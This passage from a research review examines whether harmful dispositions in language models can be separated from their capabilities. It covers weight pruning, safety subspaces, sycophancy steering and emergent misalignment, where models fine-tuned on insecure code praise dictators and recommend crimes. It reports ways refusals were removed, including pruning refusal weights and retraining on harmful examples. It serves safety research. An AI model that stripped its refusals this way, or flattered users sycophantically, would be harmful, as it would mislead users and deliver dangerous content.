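| Training on preferred answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After the model had trained on example answers, pruning reduced harmful answers mostly by strengthening refusals, so it had less effect once the researchers removed the refusals. Pruning greatly reduced harmful answers without relying on refusals only after preference training, which rewards the better of two responses. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, concentrates the ability to give harmful answers in fewer weights. They acknowledge that other kinds of further training might contribute, since they did not control the training.

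### Directions that affect safety and usefulness alike

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the weights before alignment training from the weights after it. They then used singular value decomposition to split the difference into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the weights had changed along each.

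They then trained one copy of each aligned model on mathematics problems and another on harmful answers. If $\Delta$ is the change in the weights from this extra training and the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ alignment directions, the part of the change that lies within those directions is

$$\tilde{\Delta} = U_k U_k^{\top} \Delta$$

The researchers kept this part and discarded the rest. If the directions were specific to safety, the harmful training should have retained much more of its effect than the mathematics training. These are the results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, where harmfulness runs from 1 to 5:

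| Part of the extra training kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Top quarter of directions | 53% | 1.80 |
| Random quarter of directions | 50% | 1.66 |
| All | 61% | 2.09 |

The top quarter of directions retained 43 per cent of the gain in mathematics and 46 per cent of the rise in harmfulness, about twice as much of each as a random quarter. These directions therefore had a strong effect on behaviour, but the effect was not specific to safety.

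The two effects differed more in Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. The top quarter retained about 40 per cent of the gain in mathematics, compared with 30 per cent for a random quarter. But it retained 36 per cent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10 per cent for the random quarter. In that model the directions seem to matter more for safety, though they are far from specific to it.

Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics problems and 20 per cent harmful answers, then tried to filter out the effect of the harmful answers by removing the top alignment directions from the resulting weight change. Mathematics accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, without a correspondingly larger gain in safety.

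They also considered whether some other subspace might be specific to safety. For this they compared the main directions of pairs of changes, using the measure

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their dimensions. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Mathematics training and harmful training overlapped most, whereas one would expect alignment training and harmful training to overlap most if they pushed the same safety mechanism in opposite directions.

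Activations gave a similar result. The researchers recorded them for 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The activations for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics prompts.

However, subspaces that overlap heavily can still differ in a small but important way. If two ten-dimensional subspaces share nine directions and their tenth directions are perpendicular, the overlap is 0.9, yet the tenth direction could determine whether a model refuses. The experiments that filtered the extra training are stronger evidence than the overlap because they measured behaviour.

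### How both results can hold

Orgad and colleagues removed weights from a finished model, while Ponkshe and colleagues removed part of the change that further training made to a model. A finished model may depend on a few particular weights to give harmful answers even if further training could restore this ability by other means. Orgad and colleagues found that training a pruned model on just 30 harmful examples restored much of it.

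The studies also worked at different levels of detail. In a matrix of a million weights, pruning can change only ten, whereas removing a single direction may alter all of them. Orgad and colleagues also spared the weights that mattered for harmless tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much alignment training had changed the weights. That training also teaches models to follow instructions, so the top directions were likely to affect usefulness. A search for directions that affect harmful answers but not mathematics would be more comparable to the pruning experiment.

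"Separate" also has a different meaning in each study. Orgad and colleagues count harmful answers as separate if pruning greatly reduces them while only slightly weakening other abilities. They do not think the pruned weights are a complete mechanism, and the model collapsed when they kept only those weights and set the rest to zero. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a subspace that encodes only safety and remains stable as the model learns new things. They accept that steering can change refusals in a particular model, and they tested only linear subspaces.

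The weights for harmful answers that Orgad and colleagues found are spread more widely across layers than the weights for refusals. In each model, pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers removed refusals as effectively as pruning those weights throughout the model. For harmful answers in the 8-billion-parameter model, pruning the relevant weights in half of the layers could reproduce the full effect, but pruning them in a quarter of the layers never did. In the two larger models, even half of the layers was not enough.

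Model size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Where the two studies used models of the same size, their results are much closer than their titles suggest. Orgad and colleagues repeated their experiment on smaller Qwen models and could not separate harmful answers from general abilities at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but doing so significantly reduced those abilities. The separation was clearest in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which are larger than any that Ponkshe and colleagues tested.

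To give harmful answers, large aligned models most plausibly rely on a small set of weights in addition to much machinery that they use for everything else. This is more separation than Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion would suggest, though it does not amount to a self-contained mechanism.

### A goal, a disposition or a skill?

A model can give a harmful answer without having harm as its goal. Usually it is just doing what the user asked, as it does with harmless requests. The pruning experiment is therefore not direct evidence about whether a goal is separable. The pruning might have changed a disposition (the model's readiness to answer harmful requests) or a skill (its ability to answer them well).

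Some of the evidence points to a disposition. After pruning, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 99 per cent of harmful requests, up from 85 per cent, and 70 per cent of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2 per cent. The two Qwen models still answered most of the financial questions, but often apologised first. Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the pruned weights normally suppress refusals.

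A change of disposition cannot be the whole explanation, because harmful answers remained much rarer even after the researchers removed the models' refusals. The models often produced incoherent or repetitive text instead. Some of the published examples look like broken refusals, so it is hard to tell whether the models were failing to answer or failing to refuse.

The pruned models that trained on 30 harmful examples are more informative about skill. Their answers often had the form of a harmful answer but lacked useful details. Another model rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. Unpruned models given the same training had a median score of 9 out of 10, and the pruned models tended to score lower. The pruned models seem to have regained the disposition more fully than the skill, although in one case a model condemned something it had been told to praise.

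If the pruned weights held a skill, it would be an odd one, since it would cover both malware and hate speech but much less of ordinary programming and writing. Developers train models to refuse both topics. The pruned weights may help a model answer fluently on topics where its training also encourages refusal. That role would involve both disposition and skill.

Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between giving harmful answers and refusing. To show it, they also pruned a different set of weights that support refusals:

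| Model | Weights pruned | Harmfulness | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | None | 0.55 | 85% |
| 8 billion | For harmful answers | 0.04 | 99% |
| 8 billion | For refusals | 0.73 | 6% |
| 14 billion | None | 0.17 | 100% |
| 14 billion | For harmful answers | 0.00 | 100% |
| 14 billion | For refusals | 0.78 | 4% |

The researchers bypassed refusals to measure harmfulness in the first two rows for each model, but measured the refusal rates without doing so.

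These scores alone do not rule out a single process. In both models, harmfulness never rises as refusals become more common, so one quantity, such as readiness to comply, could explain every row. Pruning one set of weights might lower that quantity and pruning the other might raise it, much as weaker and stronger feedback had opposite effects in the drawing network. Pruning both sets at once provides better evidence against a single process, because the resulting models gave fewer harmful answers without explicitly refusing. A single scale from refusing to complying does not easily explain that combination.

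Even so, refusing and giving harmful answers are two behaviours, not a goal and a capability. Pruning the weights for refusals comes close to changing a disposition while sparing a skill, since the models readily gave harmful answers afterwards, but they also became worse at explaining why requests were harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, the quality of these explanations fell from 4.6 to 3.0 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.0 to 3.7 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

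Nobody properly tested the opposite dissociation, in which a model stays willing to give harmful answers but can no longer give competent ones. The attempt to remove factual knowledge came closest. It made harmful answers score lower, but the classifier combined willingness and specificity in one number, so a model that readily gave wrong instructions could have scored as low as one that refused. Rating each answer separately for attempted compliance and for accuracy would have distinguished the two cases.

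### Showing that a capability was spared

Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruned models still understand harmful content. With refusals bypassed, the 8-billion-parameter model still labelled nearly all harmful requests as harmful, but it also labelled 32 per cent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 per cent. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores for explaining harm dropped from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 5. The models therefore kept much of their understanding, but not all of it.

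This conclusion depended heavily on bypassing refusals. When simply asked to explain why requests were harmful, the pruned 14-billion-parameter model refused 99 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent before pruning. That test alone would have suggested that the model had lost the ability to explain.

Conversely, a model can score well on a few tests and still have become worse at other tasks. Raj's experiment limited steering according to three benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. Under the three-point limit, steering lowered accuracy on mathematics word problems, which Raj tested separately, by an average of 10.24 points. It also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 6.63 per cent.

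The mathematics result is imprecise because every setting was tested on the same 64 questions. Only 14 of the 56 settings individually showed a clear decline. The effect on text prediction was measured on far more data, and it increased with steering strength.

Removing an ability may be most likely to damage others that closely resemble it. For example, steering a model against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users in order to please them, might also make it agree less with true statements. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this by presenting an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with both sides of each topic. On matters of taste, the model often agreed both that cats were better than dogs and that dogs were better than cats, but on matters of fact it usually agreed only with the true statement.

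Buchan steered the model toward disagreement, using the average difference between its activations when it disagreed and when it agreed. This reduced sycophancy fairly selectively. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89 per cent, from a starting level of 93 per cent. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, but only by 14 per cent from a similar starting level.

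A test that used only false statements would have missed this loss in the model's handling of facts. Before steering, the model agreed with falsehoods such as "the Earth is flat" less than 6 per cent of the time, so its agreement could hardly fall further.

The size of the loss also depended on the prompt. Buchan's original prompt told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation, and steering then lowered its agreement with true statements by only 3 per cent. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5 per cent of the time without steering, so there was little sycophancy to remove. Steering at the same strength still lowered its agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 per cent.

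The model represented sycophantic and factual agreement in different subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same data. But the steering direction had almost equal components in both subspaces, so the difference between them does not explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much more. Finding two subspaces does not show that a particular intervention will affect only one. Buchan's experiment covers one main model and one way of calculating the direction, and a more carefully chosen direction might be more selective. In a second model, the same kind of steering had little effect even on sycophancy.

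Comparing steering directions in advance is not a reliable substitute for testing for side effects. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected another. They could predict side effects better by other means.

Greater selectivity might require something other than steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several steering methods with instructing the model in the prompt. In both models tested, no steering method achieved a larger intended effect than prompting without causing more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effects and the side effects. Steering along a direction that changes a behaviour is therefore not necessarily more selective than giving an ordinary instruction.

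Raj's experiment also suggests a better control than removing an equal number of random weights. Raj scaled random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real steering did. The random directions had almost no average effect on the intended behaviours, while the real ones shifted them by about 12 percentage points, so general disruption could not explain the effect of steering. A similar control for the pruning experiment would remove random weights until trivia accuracy fell by four points, as it did after the real pruning, then measure how many harmful answers remained.

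## A misaligned persona that looks separable and is not selectively removed

Fine-tuning, or further training, on a narrow set of bad examples can make a language model behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original 2025 finding, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

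One explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects one of them, the helpful Assistant. Secretly giving a user insecure code fits a malicious character better than a competent assistant, so training on such code shifts the Assistant toward malicious characters.

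A misaligned persona is more like a goal than refusal is, because it affects behaviour across many unrelated situations. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this lasting disposition from its expression, since a model can have the disposition and still behave well on most prompts. The matching capability is portraying a bad character on request, such as writing a villain's lines. Nadaf tested whether an edit could remove the disposition without damaging this ability.

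### Reading the same words twice

Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an aligned model with 48 layers. To find the disposition, Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, first after instructions that described the speaker as a misaligned assistant, then after instructions that described the speaker as an aligned one. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. As in steering, these differences gave a direction, $u$, for the disposition at each of three layers. To find the ability to depict bad characters, Nadaf used instructions that always described a helpful assistant, but varied whether the task was to quote a villain or a neutral character. This contrast gave a subspace for the ability.

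Nadaf then took away the part of $u$ that lay inside the depiction subspace:

$$w = u - Pu$$

Here $Pu$ is the part of $u$ inside the depiction subspace and $w$ is the remainder. The fractions remaining at the three layers were 0.988, 0.986 and 0.994, so $u$ was more than 80 degrees from the subspace. Almost nothing would have remained if the disposition had consisted entirely of the machinery for depiction.

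These fractions are weaker evidence of separation than they look, because the activations have 5,120 dimensions, and in a space that large almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. If the depiction subspace had four dimensions, like similar ones in the study, a random direction would keep more than 0.999 of its length. The disposition and the ability therefore overlapped slightly more than chance would predict.

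### An edit that was not selective

Next, Nadaf prevented six weight matrices, two in each of the three layers, from writing anything along $w$. To measure the effect on misalignment, Nadaf paired each question $q$ with a fixed misaligned answer $a^{+}$ and a fixed aligned answer $a^{-}$, and calculated the margin

$$M = \log p(a^{+} \mid q) - \log p(a^{-} \mid q)$$

A lower margin means that the model favours the aligned answer more strongly. A similar margin for depiction compared a capable piece of in-character writing with a refusal. The selectivity score is then

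$$\text{selectivity} = \text{drop in misalignment margin} - \text{drop in depiction margin}$$

An edit that removed the disposition and spared the ability would have a large positive score. These were the results:

| Direction removed | Drop in misalignment | Drop in depiction | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition, without its depiction part ($w$) | 0.233 | 0.460 | −0.227 |
| Whole disposition direction ($u$) | 0.424 | 0.833 | −0.409 |
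| Main depiction direction | 0.048 | 0.799 | −0.751 |
| Random direction | | | −0.122 |

Removing $w$ reduced the ability more than the disposition. The interval around $w$'s score runs from −0.838 to 0.347, which includes both zero and the random direction's score of −0.122, so there is no evidence that $w$ was more selective than a random direction.

The experiment does not show that selective removal is impossible. The misalignment test had only 75 distinct questions and the depiction test only 24 items. When Nadaf analysed the results by question and item, the interval was too wide to rule out an effect of the size chosen in advance as worth detecting. The edits were also very weak: the largest drop in the misalignment margin in the table is 0.424, while fine-tuning on bad advice raises the same margin by about 30. Nadaf also edited the original aligned model, which had given no misaligned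 answers in 400 samples, so there was little active disposition to remove.

Selectivity is also a difference between scores on two different tests, and a drop of 0.2 may not mean the same thing on both. Comparing two edits within each test avoids this problem. Removing $w$ lowered misalignment more than removing the main depiction direction did, and lowered depiction less. This crossover in the averages suggests that the two directions do somewhat different things, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and unequal reliance on shared mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

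### Why perpendicular directions can share a function

Removing the depiction part of $u$, which was meant to make the edit more selective, reduced both effects to about 55 per cent of their former size, from 0.424 to 0.233 for misalignment and from 0.833 to 0.460 for depiction. If these averages are reliable, the edit became weaker but no more selective.

Suppose, for example, that a number $x$ represents how malicious the speaker is, $y$ represents whether the task is to quote a villain, and the network stores them along perpendicular directions. If later layers use $x$ to decide whether to give a misaligned answer, but use $x + y$ to write a villain's lines, removing $x$ will harm both. Nadaf's method could easily miss the second use of $x$, because it found the depiction subspace by subtracting between two tasks with the same helpful assistant, which cancelled out anything the tasks shared.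 The subspace contained what changes when the model quotes a villain, so it may leave out other things the model needs to do so.

Perpendicular directions can also affect each other as activity passes through the network. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly later activations expressed the other. Even a small overlap between directions may matter a lot. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that steering became much less effective when the directions for different personality traits were forced to be perpendicular.

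Researchers still sometimes infer from geometry that functions are separate. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the six directions it derived for different aspects of what it calls metacognition were nearly perpendicular, and described this as "confirming structural independence". Yet a single shared component explained 68 to 97 per cent of the variation in the activation differences used to derive those directions.

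Distinct directions show that a network can represent two things separately, but later layers may use both for the same function. Saha and colleagues' subspaces for motion and colour were better evidence of separate functions because removing one left performance on the other task largely intact.

### What the other edits achieved

Nadaf also edited three published versions of Qwen that were already misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight changes from this training. The component made up only about 0.3 per cent of each change, and subtracting it lowered the misalignment margin by at most 0.15.

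Another edit stopped the same six matrices in the aligned model from writing along any of 12 persona directions. Nadaf then added a persona direction back into the activations, and raising the misalignment margin took no more of it in the edited model than in the unedited one. This is unsurprising, because adding the direction to the activations bypasses the edited matrices. Better evidence that the persona survived the edit is that the edited model still represented it when reading the contrasting instructions. About 97 per cent of the direction Nadaf recovered lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear, presumably because other layers could still write there.

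Intervening on activations had much larger effects. Nadaf removed a four-dimensional persona subspace at each of three layers throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5 per cent when Nadaf removed random subspaces instead. Adding a persona direction to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time, while a random direction of the same size produced none. The subspace therefore strongly influences misalignment. But removing it from an already misaligned model while the model answered questions reduced the rate only from 27.9 to 17.7 per cent.

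None of these results shows selective removal. The model trained without the persona subspace also failed to learn the reckless financial advice in its training data. That failure is hard to interpret because Nadaf used the same alignment ratings to measure both it and the misalignment. Anything that raised those ratings in general would have produced both results. Nadaf did not test whether this model could still depict a bad character.

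Nadaf did test depiction in an experiment that prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions that the three misaligned models had used heavily. The depiction margin fell from 9.31 to 3.50, whereas forbidding random directions left it at 9.56. Misaligned answers fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent. The restriction damaged the ability much more clearly than the disposition, which is the opposite of what someone trying to make a model safe would want.

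### Three explanations for the failure

Nadaf may have found the wrong subspace, because telling a model that a speaker is misaligned might not activate the same directions that make a fine-tuned model misaligned. Successful steering with a direction also doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment, and the vectors worked almost as well as before, so many different directions can have much the same effect.

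In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find other candidates to try, individual features that affect misalignment in four models. Strengthening one feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. If Nadaf had the wrong subspace, suppressing a better-chosen feature should prevent misaligned answers while the model continues to write convincing villains. Because that feature would be found by searching, the result would need checking on new material and against random candidates.

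The removal may instead have been too crude. Nadaf edited six matrices in three of the 48 layers, so the others could still write along the same direction. A better test would be to remove the direction from a misaligned model's activations at several strengths. If the direction is right and only the method was wrong, some strength should make misaligned answers much rarer while hardly changing depiction. If both decline together at every strength, the method is probably not the problem.

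The remaining explanation is that the disposition is made out of the ability, so that a misaligned model plays the Assistant with the machinery it uses to depict villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter and colleagues traced their features to stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's alignment scores on particular questions from its activations before the harmful fine-tuning, which also suggests that the fine-tuning builds on something already present.

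Making models safer may also reduce the ability and the disposition together. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked many models to play fictional characters and scored how faithfully they did so. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, and models with strong safety training did especially badly as villains. However, those models may have been reluctant to play villains rather than unable to.

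Other evidence suggests that a misaligned model is doing more than playing a part. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to measure whether a model represented statements as true, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training a model to play historical figures raised the scores of falsehoods those figures had believed by only 0.05, while emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of falsehoods were different. A more thorough method of character training also had an intermediate effect.

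Costa and Vicente found that emergent misalignment can make a model worse at playing characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme answers 73 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48 per cent. Repeated answers by the same character became less consistent too, although scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably fall. This suggests that the model had not merely chosen a villain from an unchanged set of characters, since that should not have made its portrayals of other people worse.

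Aligned models can write villains without behaving like them, so the ability to depict bad characters does not depend on the disposition to act like one. It may therefore be possible to remove whatever makes the Assistant play the villain and keep the ability. But if the disposition depends on the ability, no edit should produce a model that remains misaligned after completely losing the ability. Nadaf's restricted fine-tuning came closest to producing such a model. It reduced the depiction margin by nearly two thirds, while misaligned answers remained almost as common. But that margin only compares the probabilities of fixed texts, so the model may still have been able to write a villain in its own words.

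The most useful next test would be to take the model that was trained without the persona subspace and gave no misaligned answers, and ask it to write villains. If the villains were convincing, that would show that the intervention had prevented the disposition and spared the ability. If the model could write other characters well but not villains, the intervention would probably have removed an ability that the disposition depends on. If it wrote every character badly, the damage would be too broad to tell which of these had happened.

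## An experiment that could separate goals from capabilities

In HM's two memory tests, psychologists could mark each attempt to repeat digits or learn word pairs as right or wrong. The motion and colour tasks that Saha and colleagues gave their networks can be scored the same way. A goal cannot be tested like this because it shows only in what an agent does, and the agent needs some skill before its behaviour can favour one goal over another.

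Test scores are an imperfect guide even to capabilities. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that a model can pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure, and can fail it despite having that ability. Goals add another difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that if a mouse cannot reach the cheese, its random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuit of the cheese.

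The two halves of the dissociation are unequal. Researchers can remove an agent's goal completely, because they can still assign it tasks and measure its skill. The ablation that targets capability must leave some skill intact, since the behaviour of an agent with no skill would not reveal its goal.

The first half of the double dissociation requires the agent to competently pursue a different goal, not just stop pursuing the old one. An agent that used to collect coins should now collect gems, and reach them as efficiently as it used to reach coins.

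The second half has to look like incompetent pursuit of the same thing, and the direction of the errors is the evidence for this. The agent might overshoot the coin and turn back, or get stuck behind the wall nearest to it. If researchers move the coin, the errors should move too. Arghal and colleagues measured the direction of errors by counting how many of their model's inefficient moves led toward a useless key. They also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal square, one of which passed a key, and the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Choosing between equally good routes takes no extra skill, so such a choice can reveal a preference even in a clumsy agent.

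*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close to the second half. It studied an agent that plays a box-pushing game, using levels built so that the agent could take either a short path or a longer one. The agent normally took the short path. When the researchers added vectors to its activations that marked squares on the long path as part of its plan, it took the long path. It was still trying to solve the level, but less efficiently. The edit gave it one particular bad plan, though, and did not weaken its ability to plan.

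### An invented agent with two ablations

The agent and all the scores in this example are invented. The agent's environment contains coins and gems, and goal A is to collect coins. In free trials, the agent starts in an open room with a coin and a gem equally far away, and researchers record which one it heads for. In assigned trials, an instruction names the coin half the time and the gem half the time, and the agent has to reach the named object through a maze that contains both. The free trials are easy so that even a poor navigator can show a preference.

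| Condition | Goal A chosen in free trials | Success on assigned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 95% |
| Ablation X | 50% | 94% |
| Ablation Y | 88% | 40% |

These scores exclude several explanations:

- A single resource whose loss lowers both scores cannot account for them, because the agent does better on assigned goals after X and chooses coins more often after Y.
- General damage cannot explain the effect of X, which hardly changed the agent's success in the mazes.
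- X did not simply leave the agent unable to tell coins from gems, since it would then have reached the wrong object in about half of the assigned trials.

If the small drop from 90 to 88 per cent is real, the three conditions form a reversed association, which is stronger evidence against a single process than the crossover alone. With about 2,000 free trials in each condition, a two-point difference would be twice its standard error.

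The scores also don't show that the agent competently pursues a different goal. An agent with no preference between the two objects would pick the coin half the time, so X may have erased the old goal without supplying a new one.

Y may not have harmed navigation much. Suppose the agent can still get through 80 per cent of the mazes but no longer uses the instruction. It heads for the coin 88 per cent of the time, whichever object the instruction names, so it succeeds in 70 per cent of trials when the researchers assign the coin and 10 per cent when they assign the gem. The average is 40 per cent, as in the table. An agent that followed the instruction but navigated badly would succeed about equally often with both objects, and even when it failed, it would head toward the assigned one. Both agents could have the same overall success rate, so researchers should report the results for each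 object separately.

Finally, choice and navigation may both rely on the parts that X and Y damaged, but to different degrees.

### A range of doses

An ablation is a single dose of an intervention, often of unknown strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, worked out how to measure the strength. They studied neurons that help four language models judge whether a statement is true. For each statement they wrote a counterpart with the opposite answer and recorded a neuron's activation on both. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the counterpart's activation minus the original one, then replacing the original activation with a value $v$ gives a dose of

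$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about which statement the model was given, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the counterpart. Suppose the activation is 5 on the statement and 3 on its counterpart, so that $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −4, which pushes it well past the value that stands for the opposite answer instead of removing the signal.

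The same could happen with ablation X. If a neuron has an activation of 5 when the agent pursues coins and 3 when it pursues gems, zeroing the neuron doesn't produce an agent without a goal. Researchers should instead move the activation gradually from 5 to 3 and measure the agent's preference and success at each step. If the neurons in X determine the agent's goal, its preference should shift from coins to gems while its success stays near 95 per cent. If success collapses when the activation is moved slightly further, X is selective only within a narrow range.

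Several doses also help with the problem of compensation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model could cause another layer to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues propose that much of this apparent repair comes from parts that oppose the ablated part all along. Within the normal range of doses, they found that such a part's contribution to the correct answer roughly follows a straight line:

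$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If own is 1 and $\gamma$ is −2, the part contributes −1 in the intact model and 1 when the dose is 0. Someone who saw only the ablation might think the part had started compensating for it, although the same rule produces both values. Of the 81 downstream parts examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

This may not explain all compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes a sizeable share to the step that rescales activations between layers, which on average makes up for around 30 per cent of an ablated attention head's direct effect. But Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in their true-or-false task.

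Millière and Buckner describe a standard account of causation, on which one thing directly causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. An ablation does not hold everything else fixed, because later parts of the network respond to it. The invented agent's 94 per cent success after X therefore does not prove that the ablated units play no part in navigation.

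Researchers should also vary how many parts they ablate, because a set of parts can be sufficient for a function without being necessary for it. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) identified 122 attention heads that carry information about which operation a 32-billion-parameter coding model should write next. The model still did well when they blocked these heads' access to the task, but its performance fell sharply when they blocked 250 heads. Yet the 122 heads were nearly enough by themselves. The model still wrote most operations correctly when the researchers hid the description of the next one from about 93 per cent of the heads in the later layers, leaving only those 122 with access.

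### Matched random ablations

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering a model's activations at one site changed its action to the intended one in 3.6 per cent of cases. Steering in a random direction of the same size did so equally often, so the steering had no specific effect. The activations at that site still predicted how decisive the model's choice of action would be, with a correlation of 0.77.

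Neurons may pass this control without carrying information specific to the question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model which of two cities was the capital of a country. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random ones had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so these neurons seem to supply a constant signal that the model depends on, with no information about the particular country.

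Ablation X might have removed a constant that the agent needs to have any preference at all. A better control would swap the activity of the X units between trials in which the agent pursues different goals. If the units carry the goal, this swap should change the agent's destination, while a swap between trials with the same goal should not.

Even a set that passes both controls may not be the only such set. Yavuz also gave three small models two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often made a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases with such a change, two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons could each produce it alone.

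Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found the same thing on a larger scale in Mamba-2, a type of language model that carries forward a compressed summary of the text. They used a probe to select 254 heads that respond strongly to the start of a text, and removing these heads made the model much worse at predicting the first few words. Removing a second set, which shared only 13 heads with the first, had at least as large an effect. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an extreme version in networks small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms fitted the same network.

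If X passes its controls, researchers can say they have found one part that affects the goal. To check for others, they could exclude the X units and repeat the search. If they found a second set of units with the same effect, the goal could still be separable from navigation, but changing it would probably require editing both sets.

### Held-out tasks

New tasks are a useful check only if they differ from the original ones in the right way. Zeroing Yavuz's constant-signal neurons had nearly the same effect on ten new questions about capitals, but this was an easy test because the model needed the constant there too. In the two-step riddles, the selected neurons had similar effects when Yavuz reworded a riddle but much weaker effects on other riddles. Rewording an instruction to collect coins would therefore be a weak test of ablation X. New mazes, new positions and coins of a different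 colour would be better.

New situations can also expose interventions that work by pushing the network's activity outside its normal range. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when every value comes from a real run. Suppose that two neurons' normal states fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). One run produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

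They also built a small circuit to illustrate what can go wrong. The circuit adds up the outputs of three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. Normal inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and no normal input activates the third. They then steered inputs from class B by adding the average difference between the two classes. The circuit assigned every steered input to class A, but for one of them the positive total came entirely from the third unit. Someone who looked only at the answers would think the steering had used the circuit's normal mechanism.

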